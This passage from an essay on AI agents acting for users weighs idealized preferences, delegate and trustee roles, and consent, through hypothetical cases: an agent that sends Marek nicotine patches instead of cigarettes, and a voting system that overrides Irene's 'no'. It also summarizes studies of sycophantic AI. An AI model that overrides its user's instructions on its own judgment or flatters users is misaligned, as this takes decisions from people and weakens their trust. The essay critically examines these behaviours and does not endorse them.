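The best reply to Rosati comes from Sobel, who has criticized accounts based on informed desires but still considers them the most plausible. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) argues that something isn't alien to you just because you haven't found out that you would like it. If you would love butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, it already suits you. Travellers who ask local people where to eat don't feel that the appetite they form on hearing the answer belongs to someone else. The idealized wish is still the person's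 own because their actual motives respond to the new information.

This reply works for Lonnie, who already wants to feel better, but not obviously for the fault-finder, because her advisor has a motive that she lacks. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests treating a person's ideals as part of their motivation. If the fault-finder wishes she were kinder, her advisor's request appeals to part of her own motivation. If Marek would like to be an ex-smoker, he has some reason to listen to one. But the builder then needs to know whether Marek holds that ideal, and somebody will have to ask him because his purchases can't settle it.

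Holding an ideal is also different from having lived up to it. Carlsmith concludes that people have to create themselves and cannot just approximate an ideal self that already exists. If so, an agent that shops for Marek as though he had already quit smoking treats as done something he would have to do himself.

### Why correct a wish at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks our wants determine what is good for us should look beyond our actual wants. He compares correcting a person's wants with servicing a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to correct. Likewise, if things are good for Marek because he wants them, his wants can't be wrong about what is good for him. Correcting them makes sense only if something other than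 his wants makes things good for him.

If Marek's wishes count because they are his, the obvious choice for a builder is to serve the wishes he already has. If his health is what really counts, the builder should defend that openly and stop describing the patches as his wish.

Sobel answers that a want based on a false picture is, in one sense, not a want for the real thing. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that isn't available. To show that corrections can be principled, he describes a test of which ice cream a taster likes best. The testers cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers her towards a favourite. Each precaution gives her a more accurate impression of the flavours, and none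 requires assuming that there is a correct favourite independent of what she likes.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how many different roles it can play. He also thinks a theory based on people's attitudes does require idealization, though not in the usual way.

Sobel's answer seems right to me, but, as he accepts, it justifies only corrections that give a person a more accurate picture of the options.

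Marek learns from reading the scan results what another year of smoking would be like. He might learn the same from a quiet week of thought, or the week might only change his mood. Five years without cigarettes would probably change his tastes.

Donald Hubin's approach, which Sobel discusses, is narrower still. It keeps the things a person wants for their own sake and corrects only mistaken beliefs about how to get them. If Marek wants above all to see his daughter grow up, and wrongly believes that his lungs are fine, patches would help him get something he already wants. Enoch objects that this approach also needs a reason for ranking some wants above others. A builder can at least ask Marek how he ranks his own.

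The ice cream test also shows that whoever sets the conditions should fix them before seeing the result. If an insurer keeps changing the conditions until the agent orders patches, the insurer has chosen the patches, no matter what the final conditions look like.

### Berlin's warning about the "real self"

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" contains the classic warning against acting in the name of people's better selves. Berlin distinguished between freedom as the absence of interference and freedom as self-mastery. Thinking of freedom as self-mastery makes it easy to divide a person into a rational self that should be in charge and an impulsive self that needs discipline. Rulers can then claim to speak for the rational self.

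His objection is narrower than it may sound. Applied to Marek, the reasoning he attacks runs as follows:

- It can be right to make Marek do something for the sake of his health that he would do anyway if he understood more.
- If he were as rational and well informed as we are, he would not resist.
- Whatever he says, patches are what he wants even now, because his real self wants them.
- Since he wants them, nobody is forcing him, and he is still free.

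Berlin grants that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, and that they might not resist if they were wiser. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone like Marek would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. Rulers who equate the two can ignore, bully and even torture people on behalf of their "real" selves, while denying that they are forcing anyone.

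Irene's builder did the same thing by describing the yes vote as more truly hers than the no. Sobel comes close to this when he says that informed desires are what we ordinarily mean by what we "really want". But he also grants that a misinformed person does have the desire they seem to have, so acting on the informed desire instead still overrides a desire of theirs. A builder who says "Marek asked for cigarettes, and we sent patches because we think he would want them if he read his scan" may be meddling, but is not presenting the patches as Marek's own request.

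The builder cannot escape Berlin's objection by predicting that Marek will be grateful in a year. The impersonation Berlin describes covers what a person would choose if he were something he is not yet. Berlin also discusses a similar promise by the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, that pupils will later recognize the reasons for what their teacher does now.

If Marek really is grateful a year later, the judgment is his own, and Berlin's charge no longer applies to it. His gratitude shows that the forecast was good, and he can adopt the patches as his own choice from then on, but he still didn't choose the original order. His gratitude also counts for less if the agent spent the year producing it, as Fichte's schooling was meant to produce adults who would approve of it.

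### Aspirations and thick values

Some recent proposals accept that raw preferences are a poor guide but seek to replace them with something other than an ideal advisor. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes attempts to "launder" preferences by removing errors and biases, because preferences cannot settle what counts as full information. It also warns that an assistant that tries to infer people's "true" values without principled limits may read arbitrary interpretations into their behaviour.

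One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about and why, and distinguish values from passing fads, social pressure and addictions. If a user says she is interested in healthy living, the assistant might ask whether she cares about vitality and enjoying exercise, or about her test results. The record should be open to inspection and challenge. A change in someone's values counts as an improvement only if it is one from that person's own point of view, for example because the new value covers something the old one left out. Someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

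One method, by Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they considered questions such as whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

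This method has the person do the reflecting instead of having a system predict it, but the designers decide what may count as a value. They filter out preferences that come from ideological affiliation, so a participant who thinks the Bible settles the question may find her view missing from the record. The designers also can't be sure that the interviewer isn't suggesting the answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves list the difference between moral assistance and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

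Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, observe that people say they want accurate and honest AI but reward flattering answers in the moment, so a system trained on approval learns to flatter. They would train AI to pursue competence within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would not relax those limits even where most people would prefer it. Within them, people keep their own customs and their own positions on questions such as whether to favor growth or conservation, where neither answer is simply correct.

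The floor protects Marek from what Kazeev and Phan call the paternalism loophole. A system judged only by outcomes would learn that lies can be useful, since exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh, even if idealized people would approve of the lie. The agent may choose which facts to put first, but it may not falsely tell Marek that the shop has run out of cigarettes.

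But the floor doesn't establish which wish the agent should serve. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good outcome, but Marek's goal is itself in doubt. An agent could buy him cigarettes or openly refuse to, and be accurate, honest and lawful either way. Kazeev and Phan also recommend training systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences, which brings back the ideal advisor and the objections to it.

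### Tests to run with the actual person

A builder can test a computed wish by asking the person to accept or reject each step of the idealization in turn. Marek should see each correction before he sees what the agent would order, so that he judges the correction and not the result. He might let the agent take account of his scan and ignore orders placed after midnight, but not let it assume that he gave up smoking five years ago. The agent should then stop at the last step he accepted. If he rejects the scan too, the agent can still recommend patches, but the builder cannot call them his wish.

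Marek can accept every step without being committed to the result, because a series of small corrections can end far from where he started. So he also needs to see the result and the reasons for it, and say whether he recognizes it as something he could want. The result can surprise him and still pass, just as Lonnie would be surprised to hear that he should avoid milk but would understand the reason at once. It is a worse sign if Marek says, "That's what my doctor would say." A builder can make the check stricter by showing Marek his own computed wish beside another smoker's and asking which is his. If people like Marek do no better than chance, the system has probably computed what smokers in general ought to want.

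The last test is whether Marek endorses the wish without the system having changed him. He should read the scan results with his doctor, or with anyone who doesn't depend on the agent, and then say what he wants. If this is impractical for every user, the builder can test a sample, with half learning the facts from an independent source and half from the agent. If only the second half come to want patches, the agent is causing the wish it is meant to predict.

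Nobody can run this test for a future Marek who gave up five years earlier, because he will exist only if Marek gives up. An agent that orders nothing on that future Marek's behalf is acting on its builder's hopes for Marek, and the builder should tell Marek this.

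## Choose the role: delegate, trustee or something between

Irene might accept every condition her builder uses and still tell the system to vote no when it predicts a yes. Both answers would then be recognizably hers. Which one the system should act on depends on its role. It could be a delegate that obeys her or a trustee that decides for her, but there are other roles too.

### Pitkin's test

Hanna Pitkin thought both sides of the dispute over delegates and trustees were right about what representation means. The represented person must in some sense be acting through the representative, as defenders of the delegate role insist. But a representative who only relays messages isn't really acting. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin concludes that the represented "must be both present and not present".

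She answers that the representative may act independently, within limits. The representative must serve the interests of the represented, who must themselves be capable of action and judgment, so someone who decides for an infant is caring for the infant, not representing it. The wishes of the represented need not direct every act, but must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". The representative must not be persistently at odds with those wishes and, when there is a conflict, must explain why what the represented want is not in their interest.

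Suppose Irene lets her system depart from her instructions, provided it reports every vote. Over two years it casts twenty votes and departs from her instructions in six. The system passes Pitkin's test if Irene objects to one of the six, then reads the explanation and sees that she had mistaken a yearly levy for a monthly one. It fails if she objects to all six and still objects after reading the explanations, since six out of six would surely count as "persistent", though Pitkin gives no number for the term.

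Informed objections weaken the case for an idealizing system more than the case for a trustee. Burke could hear his voters' objections and still think they were wrong. Irene's builder predicted that she would agree after reading the report, so if she has read it and still says no, the prediction was wrong.

If Irene objects without having read the report, the builder may fairly discount her objection the first time. But a system that dismisses every objection this way no longer treats her as capable of judgment. The builder could decide in advance that after Irene rejects two departures from her instructions, the system will go back to following them on that kind of question.

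A lack of complaints from Irene is weak evidence that a system passes. She can't object to votes she never hears about, and she may rarely complain about a system that is good at pleasing her, however it votes.

### Three questions inside the old dispute

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues that the words "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions. *Representation Rethought* (Rehfeld, 2009) distinguishes whose good a lawmaker aims at (everyone's or only some people's), whose judgment the lawmaker relies on (their own or someone else's), and how far the lawmaker responds to sanctions such as losing the next election. Burke aimed at the nation's good, used his own judgment and accepted the risk of losing his seat. But other combinations are possible. A lobbyist, for example, also uses her own judgment, but she serves a single client who can dismiss her at any time.

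Software has no career to protect, so the question about sanctions needs adapting. An AI representative responds to sanctions if Irene's disapproval changes what it does, whether because she can reset it, because the company retrains it on her ratings, or because the company fears losing her as a customer.

Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight types. In Irene's cooperative, "everyone" means the whole building and the "part" means Irene. Rehfeld wrote about lawmakers, so the AI designs in this table are illustrations.

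| Whose good | Whose judgment | Response to sanctions | A matching AI design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Its own | Strong | A building manager that chooses repairs by its own estimates, and that members can vote out each year |
| Everyone's | Its own | Weak | The same manager under a twenty-year contract |
| Everyone's | Another's | Strong | A system that carries out whatever the engineer recommends for the building, until members cancel it |
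| Everyone's | Another's | Weak | The same system, written into the cooperative's founding rules |
| Irene's | Its own | Strong | A voting agent that scores the effects on Irene over thirty years, and that she can switch off |
| Irene's | Its own | Weak | The same agent, which her bank requires as a condition of her mortgage |
| Irene's | Irene's | Strong | A debate agent like those on Habermolt, whose user can edit or withdraw what it wrote |
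| Irene's | Irene's | Weak | A digital twin that a company trained once on her old survey answers and left running |

The thirty-year agent resembles the trustee that Fulay and colleagues tested. The agent's two versions run the same code and differ only in whether Irene can get rid of it, so a builder can't determine the agent's role by describing the model alone.

An idealizing system belongs beside the thirty-year agent, because it uses its own judgment and presents the result as Irene's. Its builder would place it beside the debate agent, arguing that it serves Irene by her own judgment. But Irene hasn't read the engineer's report, so she has made no judgment about it. When the system predicted her opinion of the bicycle shed, it could at least draw on her settled dislike of spending. On the heat pumps, the system itself processed the report, weighed the levy against the lower bills,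 and attributed the conclusion to her.

A defender could answer that Irene's values determined the vote and the system only supplied facts. That may be partly true. To check how far, the builder can give the system the record of a pensioner with no savings, then that of a member who always votes for environmental projects, and see whether the vote changes. If almost every record produces a yes, Irene's values had little influence on the vote.

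### Four forms of representation, and what an AI would need for each

Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, distinguished four forms of representation, only one of which depends on keeping promises to voters. An AI system could adopt any of the four.

In *promissory* representation, candidates make promises and voters judge them by whether they keep those promises. Software suits this form well. Irene's system could promise to oppose any levy above 40 euros a month, and she could check its votes against that promise. She would need a written list of promises, a full voting record, and notice whenever the company changes the model, since an update could cause the system to break a promise without anyone intending it.

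*Anticipatory* representatives do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. This comes closest to idealization, because the representative serves a view that people don't yet hold, but here voters later get to judge the choice. Irene's system could vote yes now and let her judge the decision next spring, after a winter of heating bills. She would need a fixed date for that review, an honest account of the costs and savings, and a real power to dismiss the system. The arrangement also gives the company a reason to influence her opinion in the meantime, perhaps by reporting the savings promptly and the repair costs late.

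A *gyroscopic* representative follows an internal direction, and voters choose the representative for that direction. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, compares this to picking a willing horse rather than relying on the whip. She distinguishes it from trusteeship, which implies that the representative is wiser than the people represented. Unlike Burke, gyroscopic representatives often present themselves as just like their voters.

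An AI version might let Irene choose among a voting agent that keeps monthly costs down, one that cuts emissions and one that follows the residents' association. She picks the first and stops thinking about ballots. If the agent later votes for heat pumps because they lower the bills, it is following the goal she chose, and nobody has to claim that she would want heat pumps after an hour's reading.

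Mansbridge sets demanding conditions for this form. The voter needs good information about the representative's motives, or a record of past conduct that reveals them, and must be able to keep or replace the representative easily. For an AI agent, that means the company must publish how the agent would have voted on past ballots, keep its behaviour stable between versions, and let Irene take her data elsewhere. If a rival agent can't use her records, the company has something like the incumbency privileges that Mansbridge says block voters' power.

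*Surrogate* representatives speak for people outside their own district, who can't vote them out. An AI system could speak at the cooperative's meeting for subtenants who have no vote, or for people who will live there in forty years. Subtenants can contradict the system if the cooperative invites them to, but future residents can't, so it would have to present its statements on their behalf as guesses about their interests.

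In *Representation, Responsive and Indicative* (2010), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes responsive from indicative representatives, a distinction that applies across these forms. Responsive representatives take a position because the people they represent hold it. If Irene changes her mind, a responsive system changes its vote. An indicative representative resembles the people it represents, so its position is evidence of theirs. For example, what a randomly selected citizens' assembly concludes suggests what the wider public would conclude.

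A responsive system must be able to take instructions from the person it represents, while an indicative one, such as a digital twin, must closely resemble that person. If the builder nudges the twin towards better answers, it resembles the person less. A system that votes yes against Irene's instruction is not responsive to her, and its vote is not evidence of what she thinks today. At most, the vote indicates what she would think after reading the report, and the builder would have to test that on real readers.

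### Mill on pledges

John Stuart Mill took the classic middle position in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), which devotes a chapter to whether voters should demand pledges from candidates. Mill wanted voters to choose people abler than themselves. He expected voters and their representative to disagree sometimes, with the representative right more often, so he thought voters shouldn't insist on agreement about everything.

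In return, he thought voters were entitled to know a candidate's opinions and how the candidate meant to act. They could rightly reject someone who differed from them on their few fundamental political convictions. They should tolerate more disagreement when they had more evidence of the candidate's ability.

This gives Irene a workable design. The system states its policy before she signs up, and she writes a short list of things it may never vote for, such as evicting a neighbour. At first it may use its own judgement only on bicycle sheds. She extends that to heating only once she has seen how well it does. A new version of the model would have to start again with the sheds, because the old version's record is weak evidence of the new one's ability.

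Mill also allowed an exception that applies well to AI representatives. Poor voters in his day often had to choose between two or three rich men, and he thought they could reasonably demand a pledge to test whether a candidate would break with the interests of the rich. Irene is in a similar position if every voting agent on offer comes from a company with interests of its own. If one of these companies also sells heat pumps, she has good reason to demand that its agent follow her instructions on heating exactly.

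### Flattery, and the case for a trustee

People can approve of things that serve them badly, which seems to favour giving their representative some independence from their approval. Recent experiments on sycophantic AI, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, provide some quantitative evidence for this argument.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the crowd. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering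 version were less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. Yet in both experiments they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants called the flattering and unflattering versions objective about equally often.

In the real-conflict experiment, though, the researchers had told the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the preference for the flattering version may be a dislike of being scolded.

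Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a fairer comparison. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people.

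Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering one. Even so, they averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective assistant and 3.28 with the flattering one.

In Rehfeld's terms, a system trained on users' ratings responds very strongly to sanctions, and these results show why that can go wrong. Irene might give five stars to an agent that praises her shrewdness about the levy, and never learn that she misunderstood the levy.

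But the experiments don't show that the agent should overrule her, because they measured which answers people liked, which is different from what people instruct an agent to do. A delegate can tell Irene bluntly that the levy is yearly, ask whether she still wants to vote no, and then vote as she says. A trustee trained on the same ratings would also learn to please her, through the decisions it makes. The evidence supports letting an AI system decide for itself what to tell people much more than it supports letting it decide for itself how to act on their behalf.

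A better argument for the trustee is that instructions can't cover everything. Suppose the contractor for the heat pumps goes bankrupt on the morning of the vote, while Irene is on a plane. Her instruction doesn't cover this, so a pure delegate has no basis for deciding how to vote. A delegate has the same problem with the thirty minor items on a typical agenda that she will never read. In these cases, she may prefer a good agent's judgment to an abstention.

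One familiar argument for supervising human representatives loosely does not apply well to software. Mansbridge argues that people do worse work under tight control. She cites an experiment in which people who had been paid to solve puzzles solved fewer, once the pay stopped, than people who had never been paid. She adds that officials lose hours to writing everything down. An AI agent has no enthusiasm for Irene to dampen and can log its reasons in almost no time, so close supervision has much smaller drawbacks than it would with a person.

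### The case for a delegate

A cooperative gives each member one vote, whether or not the member has read the engineer's report. If Irene's system changes her no to a yes but leaves a retired engineer's no alone, their votes are still counted equally, but her decision carries less weight than the engineer's. The system would mostly correct members it classes as badly informed, who may also be those with the least money or time. They might well gain from some of the corrections, but they would still have less say than their neighbours over a building they all own.

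Self-government also gives people practice. Mansbridge is sympathetic to independent representatives, but she argues that even perfectly public-spirited ones would make mistakes because they lack local knowledge, and that their competence would encourage people to leave everything to them. She thinks taking part in politics probably makes citizens better informed and more critical, though she admits this is hard to measure. If Irene misjudges the heat pumps and then sees the bills, she might read the next report more carefully, but if the system quietly corrects her vote, she has no mistake to learn from.

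Even an accurate system lacks local knowledge that matters. Irene may plan to sell her flat in March, or may know that the last contractor the engineer recommended was his cousin. Neither fact appears in her budget or her voting record. A trustee's errors are also harder for her to spot than a delegate's. If two hundred members use the same model, it can make the same error in two hundred votes.

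A delegate can still question an instruction, warn the person it represents about it, and ask again. The case against the delegate role is strongest when that person can't answer in time.

### Agreeing on the norms of the role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, proposes that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. According to the paper, much existing training already works this way. The people who compare a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would personally like to receive.

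For a general-purpose assistant, the paper suggests the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences, or carry them over from one setting to another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person decide without taking a view on which is best. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse requests that would harm them.

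The paper also explains why informed preferences aren't a sufficient guide. If Irene moves in with a climate activist and comes to care about different things, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. The system has no neutral basis for serving either set in advance, so a good assistant would keep asking her what she wants.

The builder of an idealizing system could still defend the yes vote by citing the paper's statement that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. Much depends on whether the assistant raises the conflict with Irene or resolves it for her. The norms for assistants also don't simply transfer to representatives, because an assistant usually helps someone who is there to decide, while a representative acts in that person's absence.

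Irene's cooperative could write its own norms for the second job. Its members might agree that an AI proxy must cast a vote as the member stated it, may use its judgment on items the member left open, and must report each use of that judgment the same day. Members who want a freer agent could ask for one, within limits that the meeting sets. The company that sells the agents would also take part in the negotiation, but it shouldn't write the norms.

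## Check who authorized the system, and to do what

Suppose the cooperative adopts these norms and Irene never asks for a freer agent, but her system changes her no to a yes anyway. When she complains, the builder replies that she would have asked for a freer agent if anybody had explained the option to her. The builder may be right, but is substituting a prediction that she would consent for her actual consent.

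### "You would have agreed"

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that such a prediction binds nobody. He was discussing John Rawls's theory of justice, which asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, is "no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is worth far more. A buyer can't make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday by proving that you would have accepted on Monday.

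Irene's builder could object that the painting's owner would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas Irene would agree because she knew more. Dworkin's other example is harder to answer. Two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first player may be right that the second would have agreed to this before the game. But they made no such agreement, so it can't bind anyone. Mentioning it is a roundabout way of saying that throwing in the hand is obviously fair, and if so, it is fair without any imagined agreement.

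On this view, the prediction that Irene would agree after an hour's reading suggests that the engineer's report contains good reasons to vote yes. The builder can send her those reasons, but does not have her permission to act for her.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, makes a similar point about an office assistant. If the assistant orders new furniture without being asked or given permission, the employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have asked for it later. Predicting her taste more accurately wouldn't answer her complaint that the decision was hers to make.

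Good judgment doesn't authorize a system either. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes what someone uses power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right person to use it. Lazar calls the right to exercise power "authority" and denies that people gain it just by using power wisely and following proper procedures.

The best argument for counting consent that nobody gave is in the philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008). In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger objects that he never agreed to obey her. Estlund replies that it would be wrong for him to refuse her authority if given the choice, and that a wrongful refusal has no force in this case. She therefore has authority over him, just as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative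 consent. It depends on what the passenger ought to agree to, so it holds even if he would have refused.

This gives an idealizing system little help. The passenger has a duty to the injured people around him, but Irene wrongs nobody by insisting that her vote follow her instruction. Nor does Marek wrong anybody by refusing to let software replace his cigarettes. (His daughter might disagree, but her complaint would be about the smoking, and not about who does the shopping.)

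Normative consent could matter if gas were leaking and the building's control system told Irene to leave. The system would then have authority over her, as the flight attendant has over the passenger, but its acts would not become hers.

A wrongful refusal may not always lose its force. If a man selfishly refuses to donate bone marrow to his brother, a surgeon still may not take it. A builder who wants to use someone's vote or money seems more like the surgeon than the flight attendant.

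### Agreeing to the method and agreeing to the result

The system therefore needs permission that Irene has actually given. Suppose she signs a form that says, "Vote as I would if I had read the documents." She has agreed to let the system act on her idealized wishes, but she hasn't agreed to heat pumps, which nobody had proposed when she signed.

People do give general permissions like this, and such permissions can cover results that nobody foresaw. Slater grants that if the employer has told the assistant to decide a wide range of matters, including important ones, the assistant doesn't wrong her by deciding them. The employer may still feel that something is missing because she didn't make the decisions herself, even if she would have made the same ones.

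But a general permission may not cover overriding an instruction. "Use your judgment on heating" most naturally applies to items that Irene left open, and doesn't obviously allow voting yes after she has typed no. The builder should ask her: "If the system predicts that you would change your mind after reading the report, may it vote against your instruction?" She could reasonably agree to this for the bicycle shed and refuse it for everything else.

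Lazar compares authorization to consent and concludes that it must be informed, public and current. It must be informed because letting someone exercise power in secret is like consenting without knowing to what. It must be public because other people need to be able to recognize it. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad, your neighbour needs some sign of this, such as the keys in your friend's hand, or he has reason to stop what looks like a theft. Because it must be current, people need a way to withdraw it and to find out whether it has been withdrawn.

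Lazar illustrates the second requirement with a town that appoints 100 litter constables using a secret computer system that keeps no record of its choices. The next day, none of the constables can prove they have any right to give orders. Lazar concludes that the town tried and failed to give them authority. The cooperative's committee would be in a similar position if it received a yes from Irene's system and an email from Irene saying no. Unless Irene has told the committee that the system may override her, the committee has good reason to treat the yes as a fault.

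A single signature also doesn't authorize a system indefinitely. Slater argues that autonomy is a feature of a person's life over time, so people must keep making enough of the important decisions, and must know enough about them to be responsible for them. He applies this to whole societies and does not say how often they must renew their permission. For Irene, renewing it once a year and after every change of model would be a sensible start, with a list of the votes in which the system departed from her instructions.

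Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a workshop paper of September 2026, turns similar ideas into five conditions for delegating to AI agents:

- *Authorization*: users decide which activities to delegate, and can suspend, change or revoke the permission.
- *Bounded scope*: the permission has limits, such as a spending cap or a list of decisions that need fresh approval.
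- *Intelligible oversight*: users can work out what the agent did, under what authority and why.
- *Contestability*: users can interrupt, revise and refuse what the agent does.
- *Preserved capacities*: users keep enough practice to supervise the agent and judge for themselves.

Mateescu argues that using a product, or accepting its general terms, does not authorize it to act for you. Default settings do not give a system that authority either. If the voting app arrives with "optimize my votes" already switched on, Irene does not authorize anything by leaving it on.

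The last condition matters for authorization as well as for Irene's skills. If the system reads every report for her for five years, she will be poorly placed to judge whether it should continue. Mateescu assembled the conditions from earlier writing on delegation and automation, and they don't specify how much practice is enough.

### Sharing someone's values is not permission

A builder might hope that permission will follow once the system has learned what a person cares about. A study from November 2026 gives reason to doubt it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the US and UK complete a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. Three AI advisors replied to every dilemma:

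- One recommended the option that the participant's higher-scoring value favoured, and argued from that value.
- One recommended the same option, but argued from the competing value.
- One argued from the participant's own value to the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first to take a promotion, because the money would help her care for her children.

The last advisor resembles an idealizing system, which also starts from what a person cares about and may reach a conclusion the person hasn't reached. Participants chose this advisor most often as a source of advice, in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their values and their favoured option, and 29% for the one that matched only the option.

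Its lead disappeared when participants considered giving the advisors work to do. For six new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close to them or screening job candidates, participants said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which they would let act for them. They rejected all three in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting. The tasks were the same, so they can't explain the difference of 26 percentage points. When the advisor would only draft a message for them to check, participants rejected all three in 27% of choices, although those messages concerned different situations.

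Participants didn't give more permission to act to advisors that matched them more closely. Among those who let some advisor act, the choices were split about evenly among the three. People who ranked one value far above its rival, whose wishes might seem easiest to predict, were more reluctant to accept even a draft. The third of participants with the strongest priorities refused a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. There was no reliable trend in whether they let an advisor act.

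All these choices were hypothetical, and participants didn't see how the advisors would handle the new tasks. The questionnaire may also have been wrong about which option a participant would really have chosen. And in most cases people did let some advisor act, so the study isn't evidence that people generally refuse to delegate. But it does suggest that a builder who has measured Irene's values correctly still has to ask her whether she would let the system vote for her.

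### Binding your later self

The clearest way to authorize a future override is to ask for it in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter, overriding him on the authority of his earlier order. Some psychiatric patients write similar instructions while they are well, asking for treatment they expect to refuse when they are ill.

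Marek could tell his shopping agent, "For the next three months, if I order cigarettes after ten at night, send patches instead." When he orders a carton at midnight, the agent has two expressed wishes, and the earlier one specifies which should prevail. The agent can follow that instruction without working out what Marek wants deep down, which no record of his behaviour could settle. A promise can likewise bind someone whether or not it reveals their deepest desires.

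An instruction like this needs a scope, a duration, a trigger and an exit.

| Condition | Marek's instruction | A version that gives the agent too much power |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cigarettes ordered through this agent | Anything that is bad for me |
| Duration | Three months, after which the agent asks again | Until further notice |
| Trigger | An order placed after ten at night | Whenever I am not myself |
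| Exit | Marek can cancel at any time, with effect from noon the next day | Marek can cancel once the agent judges that he is ready |

The trigger should be something Marek can check for himself, such as the time. If the agent decides when Marek is "not himself", it can dismiss any order as coming from the wrong self, as the rulers Berlin described did.

The right to withdraw permission, which Lazar and Mateescu both require, is the hardest part to design. If Marek can cancel instantly, he will do so at midnight, and the instruction will be useless. If he can't cancel at all, he is bound for three months by what he wanted on the day he wrote it. Delaying any cancellation until noon is a reasonable compromise, because he can always withdraw, though not in time for the order he was worried about. Ulysses wasn't bound indefinitely either, since his crew untied him once the ship was past the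 Sirens.

Even with a good exit, it isn't obvious that the earlier Marek should prevail. The later Marek may have learned, for instance, that patches give him a rash. Ulysses would presumably have wanted the crew to untie him if the ship had caught fire. So self-binding works best for short periods and for situations the person has already been through. The agent should stop and ask when something happens that the instruction didn't cover.

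Ulysses also knew exactly what he was asking for. Irene's "vote as I would if I had read the documents" leaves the result open, so she takes a bigger risk and needs tighter limits. She might allow overrides only on levies below 40 euros a month, only until the next annual meeting, and only if she hasn't opened the report two days before the vote. The system would tell her how it planned to vote, and she could stop it with one reply. Unlike Marek, she doesn't need a delay before she can exit, because she is guarding against a lack of time rather than temptation.

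### Representatives nobody appointed

Some representatives have no permission from the people they speak for. In 2000, after the protests against the World Trade Organization, *The Economist* criticized Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, by asking who had elected it. Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, treats this as a real question about what she calls self-appointed representatives, who claim to speak for others without being elected or holding public office. They become representatives in practice when decision-makers accept the claim, as the World Bank did when it included Oxfam in talks on debt relief.

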